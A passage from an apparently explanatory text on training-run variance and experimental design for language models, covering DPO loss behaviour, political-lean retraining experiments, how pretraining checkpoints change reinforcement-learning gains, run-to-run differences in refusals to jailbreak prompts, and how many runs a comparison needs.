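−p ln σ(βΔ) − (1 − p) ln σ(−βΔ)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), Δ is the change in the log-odds of the Democratic answer since DPO began, and β is a setting, here 0.1. The loss is lowest when σ(βΔ) = p, which means that training has multiplied the odds by [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β). With balanced data this factor is 1, so the best solution is to leave the odds unchanged, however lopsided they are. The SFT loss is lowest when the probability itself equals p, wherever the model started.

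The same formula helps explain why DPO amplifies an imbalance. With p at 60%, the factor is 1.5^10, or about 58, which would take a model from 50% to 98%. Real training may stop well short of this. SFT also used a learning rate 40 times that of DPO, which may partly explain why SFT overwrote earlier preferences so easily. The difference in learning rates can't explain the balanced DPO result, because balanced pairs give no net push at any learning rate.

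The checkpoint trained only on Republican answers still leaned Republican after GRPO rewarded only Democratic ones. It probably sampled almost no Democratic answers, so GRPO had little to reinforce.

Sequences that combined DPO and GRPO often could not restore balance with any mixture in the last stage, but the effect of their order depended on the model. The table shows how many of the eleven starting checkpoints never reached an even split:

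| Model | DPO, then GRPO | GRPO, then DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 8 | 0 |

A researcher who tested only OLMo 2 would have concluded that DPO should come last, while the Qwen3 results point slightly the other way.

Two models with similar scores could also respond very differently to later changes. Liu and colleagues halved the weight change from the second of two training stages. Afterwards, 59% of Democratic answers switched to Republican in models that the second stage had turned from Republican to Democratic, compared with only 1% in models that had leaned Democratic since the first stage.

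### Fixed post-training from different pretraining checkpoints

A retraining experiment can also keep post-training fixed and vary the starting model. *How2Everything* applied the same SFT and reinforcement learning to checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B, then measured how much each stage changed scores on its benchmark of how-to instructions. SFT added between 3.4 and 5.4 points at every checkpoint. Reinforcement learning added 3.6 points for the checkpoint 10% of the way through pretraining, but 20.3 for the fully pretrained model.

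The contribution of reinforcement learning therefore depended heavily on the model it started from. If a developer improved the base model and kept the rest of the recipe, comparing the checkpoints from each stage would show a larger gain from reinforcement learning, even though that stage had not changed.

The researchers report no repeat runs, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference of nearly 17 points. The early checkpoints are harder to interpret because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. A checkpoint from 10% of the way through may therefore be worse than a model whose pretraining was planned to end at that point. The experiment shows that the results of reinforcement learning depend on the starting checkpoint, but not how much of this effect is due to the amount of pretraining data.

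### How much two runs of one recipe differ

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (October 2026), Chang, Kuo and colleagues measured how much refusals vary between training runs. They started with 75 public base models of 1 billion parameters, from 25 data recipes with three pretraining seeds each. They gave every model the same safety training twice, with different post-training seeds, which produced 150 models. They then sampled 20 responses per model to each of 3,212 harmful requests written to get around safety training.

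Each model's profile recorded how often it failed to refuse each prompt, and these profiles were then correlated between models. With only 20 responses per prompt, sampling noise lowers the correlation even between identical models. This was corrected by dividing the observed correlation by √(ρ_a ρ_b), where ρ_a and ρ_b are the reliabilities of the two profiles, estimated by comparing one half of each model's responses with the other. If both reliabilities were 0.95, an observed correlation of 0.90 would become 0.95.

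| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Data recipe and pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Changing the pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same for all 25 recipes. The remaining correlation is high partly because some prompts are easier than others for nearly all models to refuse.

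The data mattered much more for how often a model refused overall, explaining 49% of the variance in that rate, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the post-training seed. These shares are imprecise (the 95% interval for the data's share is 12% to 70%), but they show why the choice of measure matters. An auditor who recorded which prompts a model refuses would mostly be measuring the individual pretraining run, and would learn more about the data from the overall refusal rate.

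The profiles were so distinctive that responses to 50 random prompts could be matched to the right pretraining run, out of 75 candidates, 98% of the time. A sensitive test will therefore probably detect a change in behaviour when a developer repeats pretraining with the same data and recipe.

#### Repeating a run with the same seed

Fixing the seed doesn't remove this variation. Chang and colleagues pretrained one model twice more from its original seed, with the same initial weights and data order. The profiles of these repeat runs correlated at 0.844 on average with the original and with each other, compared with 0.814 for runs of the same recipe with different seeds. The rounding differences that make a deployed model's answers vary also arise and grow during training. In a shorter check, two runs on the same machine had slightly different weights after the first step.

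#### How far the refusal results apply

The automatic judge missed many refusals. Its labels gave an average non-refusal rate of 53%, which an audit lowered to 28%. If the judge made the same mistakes on similar responses, it could exaggerate the similarity between models from the same pretraining run. Two of the researchers therefore labelled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model wrote them. With these labels, models that shared a pretraining run were still more similar than models that did not, by 0.156, although the 95% interval ran from 0.036 to 0.294.

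In Liu and colleagues' party experiment, the standard deviation of agreement scores across seeds ranged from 1.2 to 7.6 points, depending on the model and training sequence. The seeds affected only post-training, so these figures exclude variation from pretraining.

Some changes during training appear in every run tested. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, gave small Pythia models sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Early in training, the models preferred the repeated name, John, so their accuracy fell below 50% before recovering. The dip also appeared in all nine further runs of the 160-million-parameter model with a different seed, data order or initial weights. This is good evidence that most runs of this recipe have the dip, but even if about 28% of runs lacked it, all nine would still show it about one time in twenty.

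### How many runs a comparison needs

In the earlier refusal example, the 7-point rise had a z-score of 3.9, but that score applies only to the difference between those two models. To conclude that their training recipes differ in effect, we must also account for variation between runs of the same recipe.

Suppose they vary with a standard deviation of 3 points. With one run of each recipe, the standard error of the difference is 3 × √2, or 4.2 points, so the shift is only 1.65 standard errors and not significant. Including the 1.8-point error from the choice of prompts would lower this to about 1.5. The number of runs per recipe needed for 80% power is approximately

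n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / δ²

where s is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the shift. With s at 3 and δ at 7, n is 2.9, or three runs in practice. For a shift of 3 points, it would be 16.

The formula assumes that the developer already knows s. A developer who has to estimate it from the same few runs should use a t-test, which sets a higher threshold to allow for that uncertainty:

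| Runs per recipe | Power if s is known | Power with a t-test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | no test possible |
| 2 | 65% | 27% |
| 3 | 82% | 58% |
| 4 | 91% | 78% |
| 5 | 96% | 90% |

Without a good estimate of s from earlier experiments, three runs per recipe are therefore too few for 80% power, and four fall slightly short. These figures leave out the error from the choice of prompts, which more training runs do not remove.

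The assumed 3 points is close to the standard error of 3.44 points that Chang and colleagues found when they used one model to estimate a recipe's average non-refusal rate. That error is nearly as large as the standard deviation of the 25 recipes' averages, which was 3.5 points. When the researchers compared two recipes using one model each, they got the order wrong 23.4% of the time. Using three base models per recipe reduced the standard error to 1.99 points.

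#### Which stage to repeat

Repeating only post-training takes less compute than repeating all of training, but it reduces the standard error less. In Chang and colleagues' results, pretraining accounts for about 63% of the variance between models trained with the same recipe. Three post-training runs from a single base model would therefore lower the standard error only from 3.44 to about 3.0 points, and more runs would not bring it below about 2.7.

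If the two recipes differ only in post-training, the developer can start both from the same base model. Any effect the base model has equally on both recipes then cancels out. With the same variance shares, the 7-point shift would be about 2.7 standard errors from zero after one run of each recipe. But this result might hold only for that base model, so the developer should repeat the comparison on several base models. The fixed-post-training experiment in *How2Everything* shows how much a training stage's effect can depend on its starting point.

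### Cost and smaller models

Few organisations can afford many full training runs. Chang and colleagues needed about 745 hours of processor time on Nvidia H200 chips to repeat the pretraining of a 1-billion-parameter model, and about 30 to repeat its post-training. At that rate, using the 75 public base models instead of pretraining their own saved them roughly 56,000 hours, five times what the whole project used. They cite another study in which each pretraining run of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 hours on older A100 chips, so three runs of each of two recipes at that size would take about 90,000 hours.

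A single training run can answer some questions because researchers can vary the treatment within it. To test whether memorised web pages raise scores, *How2Everything* put groups of documents into midtraining 0, 1, 3, 6 or 10 times and compared the model's scores on tasks from each group. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 14.0% on tasks from documents left out of midtraining and 16.5% on tasks from those included ten times. All the groups share the same run, so a seed that raises or lowers scores overall can't explain the difference. This design doesn't work for a change that affects the whole model, such as a new objective.

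Researchers usually run retraining experiments on smaller models instead of full-sized ones. Chang and colleagues tested three sizes and found that the pretraining run had a similar effect on refusals at each. Sharing a pretraining run raised the correlation by 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. This gives some reason to expect the effect in larger models, but commercial models are far larger than these, and many also go through reinforcement learning, which the experiment did not include.

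Results from small or partly trained models can misrepresent the size of an effect. In *How2Everything*, a developer relying on the earliest checkpoint would have underestimated the gain from reinforcement learning by a factor of nearly six. Liu and colleagues found that whether it was better to apply DPO or GRPO first depended on the model, even among models of similar size.

A reasonable compromise is to test all combinations with several seeds on small models, then repeat the most important comparisons at full size. The developer should choose those comparisons and the number of runs before seeing the full-size results. If the effect reverses or disappears at full size and the test had enough power to detect it, the small-model result does not explain the behaviour of the released model.
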